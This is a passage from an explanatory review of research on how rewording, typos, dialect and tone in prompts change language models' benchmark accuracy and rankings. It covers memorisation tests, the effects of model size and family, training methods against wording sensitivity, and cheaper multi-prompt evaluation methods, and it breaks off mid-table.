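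Truong and colleagues also measured the effect of adding rewrites on which the two checkers disagreed. Scores got worse about 88% of the time, so they describe their main results as a conservative estimate of the effect of style. But the disputed rewrites are the ones most likely to have lost information, which would also lower scores. Faults that both checkers missed may have lowered scores too, though by less.

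Asking people to answer both versions would be a better test. If their accuracy fell as much as the models' did, the rewrite would have made the question harder for any reader. Experiments that add polite, rude or emotional phrases avoid this problem because they leave the question's text intact. When models could reason, those phrases rarely changed average accuracy by more than 2 or 3 points. This fits the idea that damaged questions cause part of the larger losses seen after rewriting, but ignoring an added phrase may simply be easier for models than understanding an unfamiliar question.

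### Memorised wording

The third explanation is that models have memorised the wording of the original questions. Developers train models on web text, and popular benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer when given the same wording. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) adds that a model can also learn a benchmark's statistical regularities from its examples, without memorising any answers. Its score then rises even if its general reasoning doesn't improve.

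Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by reasoning and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. On the original wording, it answers all of the memorised questions and 60% of the rest correctly, so it scores 68%. If rewording makes the memorised answers useless, it scores 60%. The 8-point drop comes from losing the memorised answers, though it could be mistaken for sensitivity to style. The lower score is the more accurate measure of what the model can do.

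If memorised wording explained most of the losses, rewording should lower accuracy more on older benchmarks, since their questions have had longer to spread. Lunardi and colleagues compared the release dates of their six benchmarks with the number of models that did better on the original questions than on the paraphrases. The correlation was −0.33, which is in the expected direction, but with six benchmarks it would have to be stronger than about −0.8 to be significant. The dates also cover only 2017 to 2020, so even the newest benchmark, MMLU, was public before the tested models came out.

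The same study also gives a hint against memorisation. Lunardi and colleagues included both test questions and questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which developers may legitimately use to train models. Answers varied across paraphrases in a similar way for both, although models would be expected to know the training questions better and depend more on their wording. The researchers report this only as a qualitative observation, without separate figures.

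### A test for overfitting to benchmark wording

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD), which tests whether a model depends on a benchmark's wording. The test requires no access to the model's training data. A language model rephrases every question but leaves the answer options unchanged, and the tested model answers both versions with a single letter. If the tested model does significantly better on the original version, C-BOD labels it as overfitted to the benchmark.

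The test counts only questions that flip. Let b be the number that a model gets right only in the original wording and c the number it gets right only in the new wording. The test statistic, known as McNemar's, is:

- χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If 1,000 answers change from right to wrong (b) and 800 change from wrong to right (c), the statistic is 200² / 1,800, or 22, although accuracy has fallen by only 1.4 points. With the same total number of changed answers, a drop of 0.6 points would be significant.

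Accuracy dropped significantly for 22 of 27 open models when Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote the prompts. The average drop was 2.15% across all 27 models and 2.75% across only those with significant drops, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. If these are percentages of the starting score, the 2.15% average would mean a loss of about 1.5 points for a model at 70% accuracy.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked their rewrites more thoroughly than most. OpenAI's o3 model examined all of them and found that 1 to 2% had errors in meaning or were not similar enough to the originals. The team corrected these, and people reviewed about a fifth of the MMLU questions. But the rewriting models could insert distracting phrases, which might cause a model to answer wrongly even if it had never seen the original question in training.

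A second set of rewrites, made by a DeepSeek model at a setting meant to produce stronger changes, lowered accuracy by 1.87%, slightly less than the first set did. But the second set was closer to the originals than the first set was, with an average text similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.83, so comparing the two doesn't show how stronger rewording affects accuracy.

More accurate models tended to lose more accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that these models rely more on the benchmark's phrasing. Faulty rewrites would produce the same pattern. If 3% of four-option questions became unanswerable, a model at 80% would lose about 1.7 percentage points and a model at 40% about 0.5, because the weaker model would have failed many of those questions anyway.

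The team repeated the test on GPQA, a newer benchmark that it chose partly because models were less likely to have seen it in training, and reported similar trends. If memorisation were the main cause, the effect should have been weaker on GPQA. C-BOD provides good evidence that small losses from rewording are common, but little evidence that memorisation causes them.

### What memorisation can't explain

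Several other results are hard to attribute to memorised questions. In experiments by Romanou and colleagues, seven of eight models scored slightly higher on average with paraphrases than with the original wording, even though most of the benchmarks were old and widely used. Rewording also turns many wrong answers into right ones, which the loss of a memorised answer cannot do.

In the persona study, Truong and colleagues measured most losses in accuracy against a standard English version that was also reworded, like the other voices. Memorised test questions would favour the original over all the rewrites, but they would not explain why some rewrites did much worse than others, unless the worse ones happened to be further from the original.

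Familiarity with ordinary prose could still affect accuracy. The models trained by Janeiro and colleagues favoured answer options worded like their training text, even though they had not been deliberately trained on the test. A writing style that differs from most published text might lower accuracy for the same reason. This would be a real effect of style, since users who write that way would face it too.

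A model that loses little accuracy when questions are reworded may still have seen the test. Liang et al. (2026) describe "variant contamination", in which the training text contains reworded copies of test questions. A model trained on such copies might recall the answer to a paraphrase as easily as to the original. Its score would then change little under rewording but still overstate its ability to reason.

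## Whether sensitivity depends on model family, size or release date

Memorised questions can make one model look more sensitive to wording than another of equal ability. A model's size, age or developer might also affect how well it handles unusual wording. In their persona study, Truong and colleagues found writing styles that raised or lowered scores "irrespective of model family, size, and recency". Romanou and colleagues likewise dispute the common assumption that prompt sensitivity disappears in larger models trained on more data.

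The effects of model family, size and release date are hard to separate. A large model is usually more accurate than a small one, and a newer model often differs from an older one in training data, size and how much it reasons before answering. The best comparisons are between models from the same family that were released together and differ mainly in size, or between two versions of a model that are the same size.

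### Size

Romanou and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.1 models on the same six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they took the change that lowered accuracy most in each of four groups (word-level errors, padding, added context and paraphrases) and averaged the four losses. Padding, such as a row of quotation marks, has little to do with writing style, so the last column leaves it out.

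| Model | Average worst loss, all four groups (points) | Without padding (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.60 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.63 | 3.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.57 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.45 | 8.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.72 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5 | 5.13 | 6.58 |

With padding included, Qwen3-8B appears more sensitive than the smaller Qwen3-4B, because quotation marks alone lower its accuracy by 16 points. Without padding, the larger models in both families lose less accuracy, but the difference is small in Qwen3, where a model eight times the size loses 0.8 points less.

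Most of the gap between the two Llama 3.1 models comes from adding a persona to the prompt, which lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 14.8 points and the 70B model's by 5.3. The 8B model may have lost points for failing to put its answer letter inside the required tag, rather than for choosing the wrong answer. When the prompt contained solved examples as well as a persona, it scored 16%, which is worse than guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that the marking program could read. With typos, the two models' losses differ by only about 2 points.

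The apparent benefit of size also depends on the measure. The next table shows the effect of typos alone.

| Model | Original | With typos | Points lost | Share of starting score lost | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 | 12% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 | 9% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 | 21% | 16% |
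| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 | 11% | 20% |

Typos took away a smaller share of Qwen3-32B's score than of Qwen3-4B's, but they raised the number of wrong answers by about 40% at all three sizes. The larger models lost a smaller share because they made fewer errors to begin with. Greater size seems to have made the Qwen3 models better at answering questions in general, but not especially better at reading typos.

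The effect of model size also depends on the benchmarks chosen. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA alone, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 5.0 points under the worst word-level error and the 70B model lost 6.5, which reverses their order. The three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, lost 8.0, 7.1 and 7.5 points, so their losses no longer follow model size.

Other studies also found that larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. When speakers of African American English rewrote benchmark items, Phi-3-Small lost 10.9 points of accuracy and Phi-3-Medium, which is about twice its size, lost 5.9. Both models scored just over 50% on the original items, so a difference in starting accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

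In Dobariya and Kumar's tone experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was much more sensitive to tone than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash when both answered with only a letter. The gap almost disappeared in the later experiment, where the models reasoned step by step. The reasoning may have made the weaker model less sensitive, but the phrases used to set the tone had also changed.

Size doesn't help when a different word changes the meaning of the request. In the beginners' programming prompts, replacing "return" with "print" lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B about as much as that of the 8B model.

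In an older comparison, by contrast, scores varied more for the larger model. Sadrieh cites results from Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of scores across wordings was 0.133 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and 0.156 for the largest (70 billion). The smaller model's average score was closer to zero, so its scores had less room to vary.

### Small models that look stable

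In the paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues, model size seems to change how accuracy and consistency are related. They measured consistency as the share of questions for which a model gave the same answer in all six wordings. More accurate models were less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more consistent among larger ones (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat their answers because they understand too little of the question to react to its wording.

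Much of the negative correlation probably comes from the six models in the small group that seem to have chosen the same option number every time. Each model appears in the analysis once per benchmark, so these six contribute 36 points with low accuracy and probably very high consistency, which is enough to tilt the trend line downwards.

The large group contains no such models, because even its weakest member averages 72%. The two trends could therefore be parts of one curve, and Lunardi and colleagues describe the combined plot as U-shaped. Consistency is high in models that always choose the same option, lower in moderately accurate models, and high again in highly accurate ones. Five of the six most accurate models were among the most consistent. These results fit an effect of accuracy at least as well as an effect of size.

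The programming study by Ma and colleagues has a similar problem. The most stable of their 14 models was the smallest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its AUC-E was 0.646, which corresponds to an average elasticity of 0.97, compared with 0.81 for CodeLlama-34B. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which solved 82% of the tasks, had the lowest average elasticity, at 0.60. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers need to optimise stability directly instead of relying on scale.

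But a model can have high elasticity simply because it nearly always fails. A model that solves 3% of the tasks in both the original wording and the rewrites can't have an elasticity below 0.94, because its results differ by at most 6 points on average. The 1.5B model may be close to this. Failure is a weaker explanation for the 0.91 elasticity of Python-Code-13B, which solved 28% of the tasks.

Truong and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to weak models. On CoQA, the scores of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout varied across voices by more than 45% of their starting level, while five smaller models varied less. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was the only model whose scores stayed stable on all three benchmarks.

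Some of the variation on CoQA may come from answer length rather than errors. "Large" is also ambiguous for Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

### Release date

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and came out about five months apart in 2024. Without padding, the average worst loss was 4.13 points for the older model and 3.42 for the newer one. The newer model improved mainly on prompts with added context, where the worst loss fell from 5.3 points to 1.9. When the prompt also contained solved examples, adding a persona lowered the older model's accuracy by 14.7 points and the newer one's by 0.5. Typos lowered the newer model's accuracy slightly more than the older one's, by 7.5 points compared with 7.1. Paraphrases raised the older model's accuracy by about 2 points and lowered the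 newer one's by less than 1.

This suggests that Meta's later model is better at ignoring irrelevant additions, but not at reading damaged text. Newer Llama models didn't do better in the persona study either. Llama-4-Scout did badly with more of the 14 worst voices than Llama-3-8B or Llama-3.3-70B did.

OpenAI's models improved more on the dialect questions. GPT-4o lost 11.6 points when the questions were in African American English, while the later reasoning model o1 lost 2.6. But step-by-step reasoning removed most of GPT-4o's loss on the planning tasks, so the difference between the two models may come from how much they reason rather than from their age.

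It is unclear whether the most recent models are less sensitive to style. The newest commercial model with detailed results on typos and paraphrases is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Two other experiments include models from 2026, but they don't isolate the effect of style for these models. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with meaningless text before the question, and *RealSWE* tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on requests that were less formal but also contained less information.

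### Model family

Without padding, the average worst loss was 2.8 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5's loss was larger than that of every open model in the main comparison except Llama 3.1 8B. The two commercial models ran under different settings, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had random sampling switched off, while GPT-5 used minimal internal reasoning and might do better with more.

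GPT-5's losses were also unusually uniform. It lost at least 3.5 points with every change except padding. Even with extra spaces around punctuation, it lost 3.7 points, while no other model in the main comparison lost more than 1.1. The similar losses from such different changes may partly have a common cause that has little to do with style, such as replies that the marking program couldn't read.

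Romanou and colleagues also tested models from three more families on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA. The table compares these models with Llama and Qwen models of similar size.

| Model | Worst word-level error (points lost) | Worst added context (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.5 | −0.7 (a gain) |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 1.4 |

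Mistral 8B was the most robust to word-level errors but was one of the two models whose accuracy fell most when context was added. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern. No family was the most robust to both kinds of change. Only one small model from each family was tested, so these results may not hold for larger models of the same family.

Model family can be an unreliable guide to sensitivity. Phi-4 was the most stable model in the persona study, while Phi-3-Small lost 36 points on programming tasks written in African American English, the largest loss on code in that experiment.

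In the programming study, emotional wording changed the Qwen models' results the most. But all except one of the Qwen models were versions trained to imitate a DeepSeek model, so a difference between "Qwen" and "DeepSeek" has no clear meaning.

Model family does not seem to determine which styles are difficult, since unrelated models can have trouble with the same voices. On DS-1000, Truong and colleagues found some of the strongest correlations, above 0.5, in a group containing two Gemma models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-4, which come from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

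### Whether stronger models depend more on wording

In BenchDrift tests by Thakur and colleagues, weak models gained more right answers from rewording than they lost, while strong models lost more than they gained. The researchers conclude that sensitivity "changes sign" as models improve, rather than fading. They also infer that the scores of the best models on a benchmark depend most on the wording.

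Rewording prompts can lower one model's accuracy and raise another's even if the two are equally sensitive, because a model with few wrong answers has few to correct. Suppose that rewording makes each model lose 60% of its right answers and correct 80% of its wrong ones. On 100 questions, a model that starts with 95 right answers loses 57 and gains 4, a net loss of 53. A model that starts with 50 loses 30 and gains 40, a net gain of 10.

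More generally, let a be a model's accuracy, L the share of its right answers that it gets wrong in at least one rewrite, and G the share of its wrong answers that it gets right in at least one. Then:

- Net loss = a × L − (1 − a) × G = a × (L + G) − G

The formula predicts that net loss rises in a straight line with accuracy even if all models are equally sensitive, with the same L and G. Thakur and colleagues found a nearly perfect straight line, with a correlation of 0.98, but they interpret it as a finding about strong models.

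It also predicts the line's slope. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, L is about 77% and G about 71%, so the net loss should rise by about 1.5 points for each point of accuracy. The actual slope is only 1.08, because more accurate models generally keep a larger share of their right answers and correct a larger share of their wrong ones.

The table gives L, the share of right answers lost, for each benchmark. L is the published negative drift divided by the original accuracy.

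| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K net loss (points) | L, GSM8K | L, MMLU | L, MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 52.6 | 60% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 49.4 | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 49.4 | 68% | 78% | 84% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 59.0 | 82% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 49.0 | 77% | 74% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8 | 94% | 74% | 100% |
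| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 2.8 | 91% | 71% | 94% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 6.0 | 97% | 88% | 100% |

The conclusion reverses on the two maths benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its right answers on GSM8K, while Mistral-7B lost 94%. The strongest models also had a narrower gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy: 61 points for both GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4, against 88 for Mistral-7B. On MMLU, the share of right answers lost hardly depends on the model. Seven of the eight models lost between 71% and 79%, and only Granite-34B-Code lost a larger share. It has the most parameters of the eight but specialises in code, so size alone did not protect it.

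The share of right answers lost isn't a neutral measure either. Suppose each of a model's answers was right purely by chance, with probability a in any wording. On a single rewrite, the model would lose 1 − a of its right answers, which is 5% at 95% accuracy and 52% at 48%. Weak models may therefore lose a larger share simply because more of their right answers were lucky.

The brittleness score used by Romanou and colleagues avoids this problem, because the purely random model would score 100% whatever its accuracy. Most of the open models, large and small, scored about 50%, and the two commercial models scored lower. The changes included padding, so the scores don't measure the effect of style alone, but they provide no evidence that larger open models depend more or less on wording than smaller ones.

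### How far "irrespective" holds

Truong and colleagues report that writing styles that lower one model's scores also lower those of other models, "irrespective of model family, size, and recency". The correlations between models support this well on CoQA, less well on DS-1000 and hardly at all on CosmosQA. The CoQA pattern holds from Gemma-3-1B to Llama-4-Scout, which is about a hundred times larger, though shared faults in the rewritten texts could explain some of it.

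Some models are more sensitive than others. Phi-4's scores barely varied with the voice, while those of the large Llama models varied widely. In the experiments by Romanou and colleagues, the average worst loss without padding ranged from 2.8 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The data support the weaker claim that a model's family, size or release date doesn't make it immune to changes in writing style. Word-level errors lowered the accuracy of all eleven models Romanou and colleagues tested, and the scores of all ten models in the persona study varied with the voice of the prompt.

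The persona study offers only limited evidence about the effect of recency. Its ten models are all open and came out between April 2024 and April 2025. The largest, Llama-4-Scout, is also one of the newest, and ten models from four families are too few to separate the effects of size and date.

### Training models to be less sensitive

Since larger and newer models remain sensitive to wording, some researchers train models to give the same answer when the wording changes. Sadrieh's thesis compares several such training methods on four models, covering two families and two sizes. Every method presents each training example in several prompt templates.

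The simplest approach adds these extra versions to the training data. Consistency training also penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between versions of the same example. Contrastive training makes the model's internal representations of versions of the same example more alike, and those of different examples less alike.

Sadrieh's own methods change how the model learns from the different versions. During training, each template produces a gradient, which specifies a small adjustment to every parameter. For 57% of the parameters, the adjustments from at least two templates were in opposite directions. Standard training averages the gradients, and this averaging cancelled about a fifth of their size.

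Suppose that four templates call for adjustments of +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5 to one parameter. The ordinary average is +0.1. A method called Prompt-TIES instead works in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest adjustments in each template's gradient to zero. In this example, all four are large enough to keep.
2. It chooses the direction with the larger total. The positive adjustments add up to 0.9 and the negative one to 0.5, so it chooses the positive direction.
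3. It averages only the adjustments in that direction, which gives +0.3.

The other method, Prompt-DARE, differs only in the first step. It removes adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

To measure the effect, Sadrieh calculated the variance of a model's score on each example across templates, then averaged it over the examples. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is the same quantity as V_prompt in the brittleness score. If a model gets an example right in half of the templates, halving the variance would mean getting it right in about 85% or 15% of them. Because a model can also reduce its variance by always failing, Sadrieh repeated the calculation using only examples that the model solved in at least one template.

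Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE nearly halved the variance when training updated all the model's parameters, with little loss of overall accuracy. Adding more templates to the training data raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce the variance. Consistency and contrastive training didn't reliably reduce it either, and their benefits didn't carry over to new datasets.

The new methods need more memory because they keep a separate gradient for each template until they merge them. Sadrieh also notes that, in large studies of models trained on several tasks, carefully tuned standard training could match specialised ways of combining gradients. The thesis addresses this objection by comparing the new methods with several competitive alternatives.

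Both the training and the tests varied the template around each item but kept the item's wording the same. A model trained this way might be unaffected by a change from "Question:" to "Please answer this" but still have trouble with a question that is full of typing errors or written in an unfamiliar dialect.

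## What style sensitivity means for rankings and for performance with real users

Training has not yet removed the effect of wording, so anyone who relies on a benchmark score has to allow for it. How much it matters depends on whether they are using the score to rank models or to forecast how often one model will be right for their own customers or students. If rewording lowers every model's accuracy by five points, the ranking stays the same but every forecast is five points too high.

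### When rankings change

At first sight, the main results on rankings contradict each other.

| Study | Models | Original scores | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 | Averages from 24% to 87% | Kendall's tau above 0.9 on all six benchmarks |
| Romanou and colleagues | Six open models | Averages from 43% to 82% | A single change alters the order in 63% of cases |
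| Truong and colleagues | Ten | Far apart by design | Most models move one or two places |
| Truong and colleagues, simulation | One model at a time on a public leaderboard | Close together | Moves of −19 to +14 places |

Lunardi and colleagues ranked their models twice, once by accuracy on the original questions and once by median accuracy over the 1,000 random versions of each benchmark. This is a mild test, because each version mixed different wordings, so no model had to answer a whole benchmark in a single unfamiliar style. Many of the models also differed too much in accuracy to switch ranks.

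Tau can be high even when the top of a ranking changes a lot. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 of them are in the opposite order. On MMLU, the four best models scored 80% or 81%. If paraphrasing had completely reversed those four, someone choosing the top-ranked model would have picked the one previously ranked fourth, but only six pairs would have changed and tau would still be 0.98 (1 − 2 × 6 / 561).

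The 63% figure has the reverse problem, because it counts any change in the order, however small. If two neighbours among six models swap places, tau is 0.87 and Spearman's rho is 0.94, so a ranking that counts as changed can still be very similar to the original. The average rho is a better measure of how large the changes are. Romanou and colleagues calculated it separately for prompts with and without solved examples.

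| Change to the prompt | Mean rho, no examples | Mean rho, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrases (three kinds) | 0.84–0.89 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Persona | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Common words deleted | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Emotional phrase | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Line breaks at both ends | 0.63 | 0.74 |

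The style changes that lower accuracy most do not always change the ranking of models most. Without solved examples in the prompt, typos lowered accuracy about five times as much as emotional phrases did, but the two had similar effects on the ranking. One reason is that typos lowered the accuracy of all six open models by similar amounts.

Averaging each model's accuracy over the six multiple-choice benchmarks also removes most of the reordering. Without solved examples, nine of the 15 changes, including typos and line breaks, leave the order of these averages intact. Each of the other six swaps one pair of neighbouring models. In four cases, these are Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which started only 1.7 points apart. Rankings on a single benchmark are less stable, but some of that may be due to chance, since each model answered each wording only once.

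Truong and colleagues ranked their ten models on the original texts and again on the worst quarter of voices. A few models moved three or four places, but the best mostly stayed at the top and the weakest at the bottom. The researchers had deliberately picked models of very different ability, and they note that a model with 4 billion parameters is unlikely to overtake one with 70 billion in any voice.

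Public leaderboards are more crowded, so the team simulated the effect on the official DS-1000 leaderboard by placing each of their models according to its accuracy with different sets of voices. Positions changed by −19 to +14 places, and some models moved more than 30 places between one set and another. A five-point change in accuracy moved a model by up to 16 places.

The simulation lowers one model's score to reflect difficult voices, but leaves all the other models at their published scores from the original wording. Suppose four models score 50%, 48%, 46% and 44%. If only the first loses five points, it falls to third place, but if all four lose five points, the ranking stays the same. The other models would probably lose accuracy too, because the worst voices are the ones that generally lowered accuracy across the ten tested models. The simulation shows how close the leaderboard scores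 are, but it probably exaggerates how much a reworded test would change the rankings.

Whether two models swap ranks depends on how much more accuracy one loses than the other. If both models' scores vary across voices with a standard deviation of s and have a correlation of r, the gap between them varies with a standard deviation of s × √(2(1 − r)). With the average correlations that Truong and colleagues report, this is 0.57s on CoQA, 1.06s on DS-1000 and 1.36s on CosmosQA. On CoQA, the models' scores rise and fall together, so the gaps between them vary less than the scores do.

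The results in the first table are therefore compatible. A ten-point lead will usually remain after a change of style, because two models' losses seldom differ by that much, but a one-point lead may not. Leading models are often that close. *RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with many versions of each benchmark's prompt, which differed mostly in template features such as the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the spacing. Three of the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, averaged between 85% and 86% on MMLU. The models' ranges of scores often overlapped, so a tester could have picked a prompt to favour one model over another. Scoring rules can also reorder models without any change in the quality of their answers, as the comparison with a model judge showed.

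### Forecasting accuracy for a group of users

A forecast needs two kinds of information: how often people write in each style, and how accurate the model is in that style. If w_s is the share of requests in style s, and a_s is the model's accuracy on them, then:

- Expected accuracy = sum over all styles of w_s × a_s

Suppose model A answers 90% of formal requests and 70% of informal ones correctly, and model B answers 85% and 80% correctly. If q is the share of informal requests, the expected accuracy is 90 − 20q for model A and 85 − 5q for model B. The two are equal when 15q = 5, or q = 1/3.

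| Informal share of requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| 33.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| 87% | 72.6% | 80.7% |

The first row represents a benchmark with only formal questions, where model A leads by five points. Model B is the better choice once more than a third of requests are informal. The last row uses the share of casual messages that *RealSWE* found among developers' requests to coding assistants. The accuracies are invented, and a 20-point gap between styles is much larger than most measured effects.

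An overall average can hide a poor result for a minority. If 10% of requests are informal, model A has the higher expected accuracy, at 88% compared with 84.5% for model B. But the people who write the informal requests get a right answer 70% of the time from model A and 80% from model B. A school or a public service might choose model B for that reason. Truong and colleagues likewise argue that anyone deploying a model should consider the intended users as well as the task.

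The true shares are seldom known. A benchmark's makers can't tell who will use the models they test, and a law firm receives different messages than a homework app does. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024), which defines measures of prompt sensitivity, treats the distribution of equivalent prompts as unknown and approximates it with a sample of rephrasings. The resulting average depends on how the sample was produced. If a language model wrote the rephrasings, they may contain far fewer typing errors and half-finished sentences than users' messages do.

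A company with its own message logs can do better by classifying a random sample of requests as formal or informal. With 400 requests, the standard error of the informal share is at most 2.5 percentage points (√(0.25 / 400)). An error of ten points in the share would change the forecast by two points for model A but only half a point for model B, so a model that is less sensitive to style is easier to forecast. Even with no information about the shares, the forecast range would be 80% to 85% for model B, compared with 70% to 90% for model A.

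Measuring accuracy in each style is harder because everyday requests have no answer key. Rewritten benchmark items have one, but people who write informally may also ask about different things, and studies show that real prompts often leave out facts. If informal users mostly ask easy questions, model A might get 85% of them right despite scoring 70% on an informal version of the benchmark. The forecast then needs a separate share of requests and a separate accuracy for each combination of style and task type.

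Tests such as BenchDrift report worst-case accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model succeeds on every wording of it, so it doesn't predict accuracy with real users. For model A, worst-case accuracy is between 60% and 70%. It would be 70% if the model also failed the informal version of every question it failed in formal style, and 60% if it failed no question in both styles. Real users would see Phi-4's worst case of 38.2% on GSM8K only if they happened to choose a failing wording for every question that has one.

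### Methods for testing many wordings

Testing every item in every style multiplies the cost of a benchmark, so several methods try to get by with less. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduce PromptEval, which estimates accuracy under many templates from a small fraction of the possible answers. Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each item. PromptEval fills in a few cells and predicts the rest in four steps:

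1. It chooses which cells to test so that every template, and every item, gets about the same number of tests.
2. It fits a statistical model in which template i has an ease θ_i and item j has a difficulty β_j. The probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j)).
3. For each template, it combines the observed results with the predicted probabilities for the untested items.
4. It sorts the templates by estimated accuracy and reports quantiles, such as the median.

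For an item of difficulty 0, a template with an ease of 1 gives a 73% chance of success and one with an ease of 0.5 gives 62%. For an easy item of difficulty −2, the chances are 95% and 92%. The harder template therefore lowers the chance of success by 11 percentage points on the first item but only 3 on the second. The model comes from educational testing, where θ represents a student's ability.

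On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the accuracy quantiles across 100 prompt templates with as many evaluations as two ordinary runs, or 2% of the full grid. Fitting the statistical model takes a few seconds on a laptop. They suggest reading the 95% quantile as the accuracy an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as a low-end figure for users with no such experience. The support for the second interpretation is weak because the templates were not a sample of what inexperienced users type.

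PromptEval also gives each template a single difficulty value for all items, so it assumes that a harder template lowers the chance of success on every item. In the politeness and paraphrase experiments, a wording that helped on one question often hurt on another. These effects may cancel out in a template's overall accuracy, but the method can't identify which items will change between right and wrong.

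One could adapt it to writing style by replacing the templates with styles, such as casual or misspelled. Each row would then estimate a_s, the accuracy that the forecast requires. Only the tested cells would need rewrites, so there would be fewer to write and check. The published experiments cover only templates, so the accuracy of the estimates for styles is unknown.

ReliableEval, a method by Lior and colleagues, instead works out how many randomly chosen wordings a test needs. The tester first sets a tolerance. Lior and colleagues propose an error of at most one percentage point with 90% confidence. A reference model, preferably a cheap one, then answers 100 versions of the benchmark. The tester draws smaller samples from these results to find the smallest number of versions that keeps the mean and variance of the scores within the tolerance. All the other models then answer that many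 versions, and the tester reports the distribution of their scores.

The required number of prompt versions depends strongly on how sensitive the model is. The usual formula for the mean of a random sample puts it at about (1.645 × s / 1)², where s is the standard deviation across versions in percentage points. On GPQA, s was about 7 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 to 3 points for the other four models. The formula gives around 11 versions when s is 2, 24 when s is 3 and more than 130 when s is 7. A number that suits a stable reference model may therefore be much too small for a sensitive one. Lior and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but the two models are closely related.

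ReliableEval treats all wordings as equally likely, which is the forecast formula with equal weights. Its results can therefore mislead if real users use some wordings more often than others. ReliableEval mentions other distributions as a possible extension, and a tester with message logs could draw the wordings in proportion to their use.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It audits 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples per dataset in each of five prompt variants: a paraphrase, reordered instructions, three solved examples, a different format and a less direct framing. Besides accuracy, it reports how well the models' confidence matches their results and how often a program could read their stated confidence. It excludes the format variant from the spread between the best and worst variants because that variant interacted with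 the scoring procedure on ARC-Challenge.

With 500 examples, some of the spread is due to chance. If 15% of answers switched between right and wrong from any one variant to another, the standard error of a difference would be 1.7 points. The best and worst of four equally difficult variants would then typically differ by about 2.5 points.

| Method | What varies | Main result | Cost per benchmark |
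|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEval | Templates | Quantiles of accuracy | About two ordinary runs for 100 templates |
| ReliableEval | Mostly templates | Mean and variance of accuracy | 100 runs of a reference model, then several runs of every model |
| *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* | Five prompt variants | Accuracy and spread | 2,500 answers per model |
| BenchDrift | Wording of the items | Flips, best case and worst case | 13 to 20 extra answers per item, plus writing and checking the rewrites |

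### How many rewrites are enough

BenchDrift is the only one of these methods designed to find individual items that flip. With its full set of roughly 13 rewrites per item, 67.2% of items flipped at least once. Thakur and colleagues then drew smaller random sets of rewrites and counted how many of the flipped items they would still have found.

| Rewrites per item | Share of the flipping items found |
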